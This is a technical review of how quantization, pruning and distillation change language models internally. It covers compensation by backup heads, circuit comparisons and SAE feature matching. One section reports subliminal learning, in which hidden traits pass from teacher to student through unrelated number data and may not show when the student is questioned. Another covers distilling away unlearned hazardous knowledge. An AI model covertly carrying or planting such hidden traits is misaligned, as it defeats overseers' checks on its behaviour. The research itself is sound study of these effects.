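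Whether an answer changes after compression doesn't show whether the internal error on that question was unusually large or small. A confident answer can survive a lot of internal change. It would help to report how often the original model's answers change when it runs in another 16-bit format, since that gives a noise floor for the compressed model.

### Students that could have copied their teachers

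Unlike a quantized or pruned model, a distilled student usually starts from random weights and has to learn to match its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how closely a student matches a teacher with the same architecture, where the teacher's weights would give a perfect match. On handwritten digits, a small student with enough data agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small images in 100 classes, a student with the ResNet-20 architecture agreed with its teacher on only about 77%.

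Even 77% agreement needs a baseline, because independently trained models also agree on many questions. If three such models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the 95% model can agree with the 55% model on at most 60% of questions, but must agree with the 75% model on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained control students in the same way from a different teacher. These often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did, so much of the agreement came from both networks being good at the task.

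They then tried to find out why the students fell short. Lack of capacity wasn't the cause, since the student had as many parameters as the teacher. Results were similar with other architectures, on ImageNet and on a text dataset. Altering the training images in various ways to give the student more examples helped a little, but even the best method reached only 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks.

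The remaining cause was optimization. A matching student existed, but ordinary training didn't find it. The ResNet-20 student didn't match its teacher even on its own training images, where agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% when Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random weights, but not when they used 25% of the teacher's weights.

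In another test, the student started from the weights the teacher had before its own training. CKA between the two networks' early layers rose from 0.939 to 0.951, but agreement on test images stayed at 77%. Despite the high CKA, the networks gave different answers on nearly a quarter of the images.

Higher fidelity didn't always mean a better student, either. When teacher and student had the same architecture, the student could be more accurate than the teacher, and extra training images that raised fidelity lowered the student's accuracy. With a stronger teacher made of several networks, the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated but not always the most accurate.

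### Distillation fidelity in the 2025 studies

Three studies from 2025 revisited the question with better controls or with language models. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of students with the same architecture and training examples. In each pair, one student learned from the teacher's probabilities and the other from the true labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the label-trained student scored 35.4% and the distilled student scored 25.5 points higher. With the whole dataset, the gap was 2.1 points.

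Across these dataset sizes, the distilled student's advantage over the label-trained student grew with the gap in their agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%. Stanton and colleagues found a looser connection, but their experiments mostly gave the student at least as much data as the teacher had, and distillation adds little to accuracy in that setting.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also used CKA to compare the students' features with the teacher's. Distilled image students were closer to the teacher than label-trained ones, particularly with little data, but distilled language students were often further away. Yet when data was scarce, distillation improved the language students' predictions too. So a student can benefit from a teacher's outputs without its features becoming more like the teacher's, at least as measured by CKA, which mostly reflects high-variance directions.

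Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation improved mathematics results by 10.4% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen and by 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. On all six mathematics benchmarks, students that agreed more with their teachers tended to perform worse, though the correlation was statistically significant on only two (−0.63 and −0.37).

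Ramesh and colleagues also used BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, to compare the reasoning that students and teachers wrote out. Its correlation with performance on the mathematics benchmarks ranged from −0.25 to 0.01 and was never significant. BLEU gives a low score to the same argument in different words, but a comparison based on sentence embeddings ranked the students almost identically. Both methods measure similarity between texts, and two models can write similar solutions after different internal computations. The negative correlations are hard to compare with the positive ones of Lanzillotta and colleagues, who subtracted the agreement of a matched student trained on labels. Ramesh and colleagues used total agreement, including whatever agreement the student would have had without distillation.

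*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) used seven datasets and a random control to show which gains don't depend on the teacher's knowledge. The control often produced the largest improvements in accuracy and loss. Where something did transfer from the teacher, the student's agreement with it rose disproportionately on questions the teacher got wrong. Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared right answers, since two competent models will agree on many right answers anyway. But shared errors are still evidence about outputs, and a student could learn a teacher's mistakes without learning the computation that produced them.

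### How the rest of the network can hide damage

Matching outputs may reveal little about the inside. One reason is compensation, in which undamaged components offset part of the damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measure compensation in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* by accounting for every contribution to one simple decision.

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". The model's margin *m* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Every head and MLP layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so one can calculate how much each vector directly raises or lowers the margin. Two groups of heads matter most. Retrieval heads attend to "Mary" earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads, in later layers, attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower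 its logit.

Gupta and colleagues damage some retrieval heads and compare the result with a clean run on the same prompt. They define five quantities, all in logits:

- *D*, the damage, is the direct contribution that the targeted retrieval heads lose.
- *H*, the output harm, is the fall in the margin *m*.
- *R*, the released suppression, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract. They respond to the signal from the retrieval heads, so a weaker signal can produce weaker suppression.
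- *B*, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- *N*, the normalization term, covers the final rescaling of the residual stream, which changes when the vector it rescales changes.

The margin falls by *D* and recovers by the other three amounts, so

H = D − R − B − N

This equation follows from the definitions, but the size of each term has to be measured by experiment. Any of *R*, *B* and *N* can be negative, in which case it adds to the harm.

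Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the ten strongest retrieval heads in the language model Pythia-410M to 4 bits. Those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution to the output margin, but the margin fell by only 0.54. The other terms in the margin offset the remaining 1.16 logits, or 68% of the loss, so measuring only the output would have missed most of the damage to the heads.

In an experiment on a larger model, GPT-2 XL, switching off the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of that and the backup response 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

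Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. They switched off retrieval heads and compared the models at equal damage of 0.5 logits. The 410M model lost nothing at the output, where its margin ended about 0.05 logits above the clean value. In the 12B model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits reached the output.

They repeated the test on 2,000 new prompts, with damage of about 0.8 logits:

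| Model | Damage D | Released suppression R | Backup B | Normalization N | Output harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

At the output, the three smaller models have slightly larger margins than before the damage, while the three larger ones have lost more than half of theirs. The change occurs sharply between 1.4B and 2.8B. Among the smaller models, the 410M model compensates mostly through released suppression, and the 1B and 1.4B models almost entirely through backup.

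To test whether these responses protect the answer, Gupta and colleagues held the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their clean outputs. In the 410M model, harm rose from −0.07 to 0.73 logits, nearly the full damage of 0.80. Holding only the backup heads in the 12B model raised harm by 0.30, even though the net change in direct contributions from its attention heads was only 0.07. Larger models therefore still have protective responses. Other heads may be cancelling them out, but nobody has tested that.

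Quantization shows a similar trend. When Gupta and colleagues quantized retrieval heads across the Pythia models, the share of the damage that reached the output was 55% at 410M parameters and 91% at 12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, it was 41% at 125M and 98% at 6.7B.

These results come from one name-retrieval task with sentences built from 30 templates, and an internal error signal might have much more backup or none. The 410M experiment that lost 1.70 logits used a deliberately bad quantizer, whose grid stretched far beyond the range of the weights. The comparison across sizes used a sensible grid, and the 1.4B and 2.8B models never reached 0.5 logits of damage, so ordinary 4-bit rounding may leave much less to compensate for.

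The compression was also simulated. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of selected heads but did the arithmetic in 32 bits, and they left the copy-suppression heads intact. A real quantizer usually rounds almost everything, including the components that would compensate. The group's pruning tests give some reason for caution, because they removed half of the eligible heads, which could include ones that compensate. When heads were chosen at random, repair averaged around zero and had no consistent trend with size.

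Compensation can also run out, because copy-suppression heads can't remove more suppression than they were applying, unless they begin to boost the right answer. In the 410M model, almost all of the suppression was gone once ten retrieval heads were off. Two models can therefore have the same margin even though one has used up its capacity to compensate for further damage, such as a second round of compression.

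### What a match supports

If two models give different answers to the same input, something inside them differs. But matching answers don't prove that the models match inside, except in an ideal case. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that for a broad class of models, including language models, identical output distributions imply representations that are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. A linear probe that worked on one model would then have an exact equivalent in the other. This result requires identical probabilities for every possible output, as well as some technical conditions, and no benchmark comes close to showing that.

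*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have nearly identical output distributions, as measured by KL divergence, and still have dissimilar representations. One way this can happen is through unlikely outputs. If a teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion, that token adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence, but the two models' logits for it differ by 6.9 relative to a token on which they agree.

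*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* shows that a distance based on logit differences limits how far two models' representations can diverge. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to minimise that distance kept more of the concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Anyone with access to both models' logits should therefore compare them directly as well as computing KL divergence.

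A good match supports using the compressed model in place of the original on inputs like those in the test. If the two agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of questions of that kind. This result doesn't extend to other kinds of input, such as the rare images on which Hooker's pruned networks failed. It also doesn't show that the same features or circuits produced the answers. Duan found damaged SAE features in a quantized model whose perplexity had improved, and Haskins and Adams found that a distilled student had reorganised its teacher's circuits.

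A match is weakest as evidence about internal signals that don't affect the tested outputs. Suppose a model has an internal error signal that affects its output only when someone asks whether it is sure. A multiple-choice benchmark doesn't include that question, so a compressed model could lose the signal completely and still give the same answers as the original. An output test could detect the loss only if it covered something that depends on the signal, such as the model's confidence in each answer.

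## Comparing a distilled student with its teacher

Haskins and Adams compared how GPT-2 and its distilled student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers, internally perform one small task. The task is to continue a number sequence scattered among other words ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2" and so on). They scored each model by its margin, the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. GPT-2's average margin was 6.12 and DistilGPT2's was 3.75, so both can do the task.

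### Finding the circuit in each model

Haskins and Adams went through the layers from last to first and then from first to last, ablating one head or MLP at a time by replacing its output with its average output over prompts with scrambled numbers. They kept a component in the circuit if ablating it reduced the margin by at least 20%. They then tested the connections between the remaining components in a similar way.

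Two ablation checks support these circuits. Each model kept about 80% of its margin when everything outside its circuit was ablated. Ablating only the circuit lowered the margins to −0.28 and −0.31, so both models slightly favored repeating the last number. Cutoffs between 10% and 30% gave circuits of nearly the same size.

This method identifies the components of a circuit but not what each one does. Haskins and Adams inferred each head's function from its attention pattern, then tested these interpretations with activation patching and linear probes.

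### What survived, merged or disappeared

Three of the teacher's important heads have a clear counterpart in the student, and one has none. (Layers and heads both count from 0.)

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | Margin GPT-2 loses without it | Margin DistilGPT2 loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the final token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
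| Works out the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |
| Attends to repeated elements | Layer 1, head 5 | None | 28% | – |

The student's version of the next-number head is more specialised than the teacher's. When Haskins and Adams converted each head's output directly into token scores, the correct next number was in the top five for 87% of examples in GPT-2 and 97% in DistilGPT2. The last number in the prompt was also in the top five for 59% of examples in GPT-2, but only 4% in DistilGPT2.

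The name of the missing head is somewhat misleading. Earlier researchers thought it detected repetition, but a probe on layer 1 was only 56.5% accurate at detecting whether a token had appeared before, and the head seems mainly to encode the previous number. Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation dropped it because few tasks require it. Still, without it, the teacher loses over a quarter of its margin on this task.

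To compare MLPs, Haskins and Adams took the three directions along which each MLP's activations vary most and averaged the cosine similarities between the teacher's directions and the student's. The student's MLP 4 resembles both MLP 9 (0.63) and MLP 10 (0.69) in the teacher, and all three help to compute the next number. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged the teacher's two MLPs, but the scores would be much the same if MLPs 9 and 10 resembled each other.

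The teacher's MLP 8 has no close match in the student. It pushes GPT-2 towards repeating the last number, and ablating it raises the margin by 0.146, so the student does better on this task without it.

### Did the student learn these heads or start with them?

All three surviving heads have the same head number in both models. If DistilGPT2 had started from random weights, all three would match by chance about once in 1,728 cases. On a second task, completing a sentence with the right name, the two most closely matched heads also share a number (layer 4, head 11 in the teacher and layer 2, head 11 in the student), but the heads in three looser matches do not.

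Haskins and Adams report the student's training data and loss, but not its starting weights. DistilGPT2 most likely started with copies of some of its teacher's layers, with the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9 becoming the student's layers 2, 3 and 4. The cosine similarities between MLPs support this, because there is no reason to expect directions in two separately initialised networks to line up.

If so, layer 8 was never copied, since the student has no layer between its copies of layers 7 and 9. The student also has only two layers before its copy of layer 4, so at least two of the teacher's first four layers are missing, possibly including layer 1. The missing head and MLP may therefore have been gone before distillation began, in which case distillation neither removed nor rebuilt them. Comparing the two models' published weights could check this.

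### Greater reliance on fewer components

Ablating any of the three shared heads hurts the student about twice as much as the teacher. Averaged over every head and MLP, a single ablation also hurts the student more in all three model pairs. It reduced the margin by 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2, by 6.3% in BERT and 16.9% in its student DistilBERT, and by 0.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2% in its student Minitron 4B.

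Part of this gap comes from size alone. Each student has half as many layers, so if the same total effect were spread over half as many components, the average would double. The actual ratios are higher, at 4.0, 2.7 and 2.6. Haskins and Adams attribute the students' fragility to a lack of backup heads. This fits what Gupta and colleagues found about compensation, but Haskins and Adams didn't measure compensation directly.

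The BERT pair also shows that similar activations can differ in importance. The activations of the final MLPs in BERT and DistilBERT have a cosine similarity of 0.93, yet ablating this MLP reduces the teacher's margin by 77% and the student's by only 5%. Someone comparing only activations would have concluded that distillation preserved this MLP. However, both models are weak at the task, with margins of 1.17 and 0.49, so these percentages are less reliable.

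Minitron is a different kind of student because it starts from its teacher's pruned weights. Its developers kept 16 of Llama's 32 layers, then trained the result on the teacher's outputs for 94 billion tokens. Any similarity between the two therefore mostly shows what survived pruning and retraining, and is weak evidence of what a student can learn from outputs. Even though Minitron started from Llama's weights, ablating any one of eight components reduced its margin by at least 20%, compared with two components in Llama. Minitron's margin before ablation was slightly higher than its teacher's (4.87 against 4.18), so a test of outputs alone would not have revealed this difference.

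### Reducing the comparison to one score

Tracing circuits by hand is too slow for large models, so Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. They ablate every component and divide the fall in the margin by the largest fall in that model, which gives each component an influence *I* between 0 and 1. Then they match each teacher component to the student component with the most similar activations. With *S* as that similarity and |M| as the number of pairs, the score is

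A = (1/|M|) Σ S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

Suppose a teacher head with influence 0.5 matches a student head with influence 0.9, and their similarity is 0.95. The pair contributes 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 to the sum. On number sequences, the score is 0.98 for the Llama pair, 0.95 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.89 for the BERT pair.

These values look too high because components that do nothing in either model count as full agreement. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs. If only five of them mattered and the student made no use of their counterparts, the score could still be 151/156, or 0.97. Something like this seems to happen when the numbers are written as words. The alignment score is 0.94, even though GPT-2 has a margin of 3.81 and DistilGPT2 has a margin of −1.64, which means that DistilGPT2 scores the wrong token above the right one.

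Two models can also score high without being teacher and student. GPT-2 and DistilBERT score 0.77, although DistilBERT is not GPT-2's student and has a different architecture. When Haskins and Adams tried eight other ways of scaling influence and matching components, the three pairs always came out in the same order, but the score for GPT-2 and its student ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. The score may help to choose between several students of one teacher, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the teacher a student kept.

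### Self-reflection in distilled reasoning models

R1's written reasoning is more relevant to self-monitoring than number sequences are, because the models that DeepSeek trained on it often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and check their work. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) looked for the features behind this behavior. They trained crosscoders on three distilled Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each paired with the Qwen model it was made from. The crosscoders' 400 million training tokens were half R1 reasoning and half general text.

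Most features had vectors of about the same length in both models. Of the features that were much stronger in the distilled model, some fired when it expressed doubt and corrected itself, and others when it verified a calculation. Adding the vector of one of these features to the distilled model's activations made it produce extremely long reasoning about "What is 5-1?", checking the answer again and again. Adding the vector of a feature associated with conclusions shortened its reasoning. When asked what follows 16, 32 and 48, the model had originally considered multiplication and other patterns, but with this vector added it found the difference of 16, tested it once and answered 64.

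Baek and Tegmark also ablated features that fire on words such as "Wait". The distilled model's logit for the word fell sharply, while the base model's hardly changed. This test is biased towards their conclusion because they chose features with longer vectors in the distilled model, so removing them takes more away from that model. The steering results are more persuasive, but they show only that a feature controls how much the model checks. The feature could do that without tracking whether an answer is likely to be wrong.

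It is also unclear where the features came from. The crosscoders compare each student only with its own base model, so they can't show that R1 has the same features. They also don't prove that the base model lacked them, because a weak feature can look absent in a crosscoder. Baek and Tegmark found some features on the base model's side that also fired during reasoning, but they think these only detect the word "wait", because manipulating them didn't make the base model correct itself more.

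*From Emergence to Control* (2025) studies self-reflection in both plain and R1-distilled Qwen models, the right comparison for finding out what the base could already do. However, its prompts give only the distilled models the marker that opens a reasoning passage, so a difference in reflection could come partly from the prompt. Determining whether the distilled models' features are specific to R1 would require R1's own activations on the same text and a copy of the base trained on a similar amount of reasoning from another source. If that copy developed the same features, they would not be specific to R1.

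### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The starting weights matter even more in subliminal learning, where a student picks up a trait that its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers. The student then preferred owls too. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

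A short calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose both models begin with weights θ, and the teacher then moves by a small amount δ. Its outputs change by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, it moves by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

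δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the outputs reflect any of the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. So the student's first step moves it towards the teacher's weights. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee is local even when the starting weights match. Later steps may not stay aligned with the teacher's change, particularly if the teacher has moved far from its starting weights.

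Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a teacher to love an animal shifts its residual stream in a fairly consistent direction, and that training a student on numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student's residual stream in a similar direction. When they removed the teacher's direction while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. Resetting the student along the direction it had learned removed over half of the preference. Students also learned random, meaningless directions, so a student can acquire an internal shift that questions about its preferences would not reveal.

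The explanation also accounts for some failures. Adding the vectors directly for four of the 16 animals did not change the original model's stated preference, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. The vectors also don't transfer between models. Steering OLMo 3 with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same trait.

This happens only under limited conditions. The experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each matrix. The rank of the correction determines how complex it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning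 only with low-rank training.

Testing a student in only one context could also miss a trait. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen.

Distillation for compression normally trains all of the student's weights, so these results don't show that it passes on hidden traits. Cloud and colleagues got strong effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains its models. The effect would most plausibly appear in a student like Minitron, which starts with part of its teacher's network. But these experiments used students the same size as their teachers, and removing half the layers may disrupt the shared structure that the effect depends on.

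### What a fresh student leaves behind

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the starting weights more directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. The English-only model was the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs on English and Korean text until the KL divergence was close to zero.

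Neither student's outputs showed any knowledge of Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student improved quickly, while the fresh student learned at about the same rate as the teacher that had never seen Korean. The two students matched the same teacher but differed internally, because the formerly bilingual one had kept something useful for Korean. The same thing happened with models that could add and subtract but had to stop multiplying and dividing.

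The next experiment is closer to ordinary distillation. Lee and colleagues suppressed the bilingual model's Korean with three existing unlearning methods, one of which trains the model to give every token equal probability when it reads Korean. Each suppressed model could relearn Korean quickly. They then distilled each one into a fresh network of the same architecture. These students kept the suppression and relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed models did.

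Unlearning had removed most of the information about Korean from the teacher's outputs, so this student had little to learn from, whereas Hinton's small network learned about 3s from its teacher's probabilities. The results were weaker where unlearning had worked badly. One method left the arithmetic model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for another, and the student distilled from that model was less resistant to relearning.

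Lee and colleagues also tried starting points between the old weights and a fresh network:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network to replace. As α increased, the student relearned more slowly but took longer to train. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much computation. Stanton and colleagues likewise found that the result depended on how much the student's starting weights drew on the teacher's final weights.

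The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, where the aim was to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The distilled model relearned that knowledge more slowly, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained it too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

These experiments suggest a hypothesis about self-monitoring. If a teacher's error signal doesn't affect its outputs on the distillation text, distillation wouldn't train a randomly initialized student to develop one, though a student made by pruning the teacher might keep it. If the signal does affect the outputs, perhaps by making the teacher's probabilities less confident before a mistake, even a randomly initialized student could learn something from it. But the researchers had deliberately suppressed the Korean ability they tested, and an error signal might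 behave differently.

### Training the student to match the inside

Feature matching, the obvious way to make a student resemble its teacher internally, trains the student to reproduce some of the teacher's internal activations. FitNets (Romero et al., 2014) trained a middle layer of the student to match a middle layer of the teacher. MiniLM (2020) trained the student to match the attention patterns in the teacher's last layer and the relations between that layer's value vectors, which carry the information that attention heads pass between tokens.

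Such losses don't guarantee that the student will work the same way as the teacher. According to Haskins and Adams, *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that standard distillation often led students to rely on simple, spurious cues instead of the teacher's reasoning. Two stricter methods reduced the problem but didn't ensure that the whole mechanism transferred. One matches how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in the input, and the other trains their representations of the same example to correspond. Wu and colleagues tested for transfer by changing the inputs and observing the outputs, so they didn't examine the circuits.

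Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tried to transfer a known circuit. They used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters as the teacher and smaller ones as students. The two tasks were tracking which object is in which box and inferring what a character in a story believes. They identified the important heads in each model, then paired the student's with the teacher's. The loss added a penalty of 1 − CKA for each pair of heads to the usual penalty for disagreeing with the teacher's answers. They updated only the student's circuit heads, which made up 11 to 15% of its attention heads.

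These are the accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter student:

| Training | Box tracking | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Same, plus matching whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Same, plus matching paired heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Same, plus matching random heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| The teacher itself | 0.85 | 0.76 |

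Matching paired heads gave the best student on both tasks, though its advantage over matching whole layers was not statistically significant for beliefs. The choice of pairs matters, since matching heads at random gave worse results than no training.

Wadhwa and colleagues examined the internals of the 1-billion-parameter student after training it on boxes, because higher accuracy doesn't show that the circuit transferred. The average CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. That increase is unsurprising because CKA was part of the loss, but the other two tests are more independent. In the heads that fetch the answer, attention to the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on answers alone. The correlation between the causal importance of each student head and its teacher counterpart rose from 0.18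 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. The student's circuit therefore became considerably more like the teacher's, but the two were still far from identical.

Wadhwa and colleagues use a crude method to pair heads. They measure ablation effects in both models relative to the student's normal accuracy, which cancels out when they compare the two. In effect, they pair heads whose removal leaves the student and the teacher equally accurate. If removing a head lowers the student's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.70, its match would be a head whose removal lowers the teacher's from 0.85 to 0.70, so a 2-point drop could be matched with a 15-point drop. The random control shows that this method works better than chance, but matching heads by what they do might work better still.

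The training takes little compute, and all of these experiments ran on a single graphics card. Most of the effort goes into preparation. Researchers need access to the teacher's weights and must know which circuit performs the task, and the student must already have a weak version of the ability. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend ordinary distillation for making a generally capable small model, with circuit distillation as a possible addition for a specific ability. To use circuit distillation for self-monitoring, researchers would first have to find the teacher's error-monitoring circuit. If the error signal varied little, they would also need a measure other than CKA, which would barely detect it.

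## Comparing a pruned model with the original

Borobia and colleagues removed 20 to 60% of the individual weights in Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and did not train the models further. They chose which weights to remove either by magnitude or with Wanda, which also uses the size of each weight's input. They then trained new SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer of each version of a model, and counted how many of the original's features had a match in the pruned model.

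| Model (perplexity before pruning) | Weights removed | Features matched, magnitude | Features matched, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | 20% | 73% | 84% | 94 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | 30% | 52% | 67% | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | 60% | 1% | 17% | over 1 million | 110,751 |
| Gemma 2 2B (410) | 30% | 21% | 79% | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (18) | 50% | 51% | 71% | 2,583 | 53 |

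More features matched under Wanda in every case, and the gap was widest in Gemma 2.

Borobia and colleagues were most struck that rare features tended to have a match more often than frequent ones. They sorted the original model's features into five groups by how often they fire. In Gemma 3 with 30% of the weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth had a match, against 15% of the most frequent fifth. In Llama with half of the weights removed by Wanda, the figures were 91% and 23%. In 11 of 17 conditions, the match rate fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. Their explanation is that frequent features depend on weights that many computations share, so almost any deletion disturbs them, while a rare feature depends on a few weights that pruning may spare.

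If that is right, pruning may preserve a signal that fires only occasionally, such as a warning that an answer is wrong. But the match rates have a problem.

### A seed that both SAEs seem to share

Borobia and colleagues set their noise floor by comparing SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, which shared only 1 to 4% of their features. After light pruning, 50 to 80% of features matched, 18 to 29 times the floor, so they conclude that the match rates measure a real effect of pruning.

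The size of the gap is suspicious, though, because a second SAE trained on the original model should resemble the first at least as much as an SAE trained on a pruned copy does. The most likely explanation is that the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same random weights. The study suggests this by using seed 0 as its reference when it compares conditions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, raise the same concern about earlier work that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Those SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and DeepMind had used one seed for all of them.

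Shared initialization could also produce the result about rare features. A feature that seldom fires gets few training updates, so it may stay close to its initial direction in both SAEs and match regardless of how pruning changed the model. When SAEs start from different seeds, rare features are normally the hardest to find in more than one SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The features that reappeared in nearly every SAE fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and those that reappeared in almost none fired on 0.18%.

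Matching the original's SAE with a pruned model's SAE trained from another seed would be an easy way to check how much the shared seed affects the result. Until someone does this, "79% of features survived" is too strong a reading of the Gemma 2 result. The comparison between pruning methods is safer, because a shared seed would raise the match rate for both. It still indicates that magnitude pruning changed the activations more than Wanda did.

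The floor also depends heavily on the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that seeds shared 30% of features for Llama 3 8B and 42% for Pythia-160M. In GPT-2, the average feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing. The SAEs in the pruning study probably did so badly because they were trained on only 1.5 million tokens, repeated many times. This is less data than the smallest sample mentioned earlier from Ghosh and colleagues.

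### Matching features in a model that no longer works

In the pruning study's results for Gemma 3, Wanda has worse perplexity than magnitude pruning at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity (9,315 against 4,472 at 40%). It is better only at 50% and 60%, where both pruned models are useless. These results contradict the study's claim that Wanda consistently outperforms magnitude pruning. Wanda kept more matching features even at 20% and 30%, so someone choosing between the methods on that basis would have picked the model that predicts text less well.

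Borobia and colleagues applied a published Gemma Scope SAE, trained on the unpruned Gemma 3, to the pruned versions without retraining it. The SAE left 1.1% of the variance in the activations unexplained on the original model, and 2.4% after Wanda had removed half of the weights. They recommend reusing existing SAEs on this basis, but the result is strange because that pruned model has a perplexity of 34,020. This means it is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing at random from 34,020 options.

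Both measurements can be right. The SAE takes its input from a middle layer, and pruning later layers can ruin the output without changing that input. Like CKA, explained variance mostly reflects the directions that vary most. The SAE reconstructs 98.9% of the original model's variance with about 11 active features per token, so a few directions probably account for nearly all of it. Pruning could leave those directions almost unchanged while destroying many weaker signals.

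New SAEs trained on the pruned models can even explain more of the variance in activations than those trained on the original. In Gemma 3, the unexplained variance fell from 36.7% in the original to 24.1% after Wanda removed 60% of the weights. Borobia and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning simplified the activations. They may be right, but activations can also become simpler when a model stops distinguishing between inputs.

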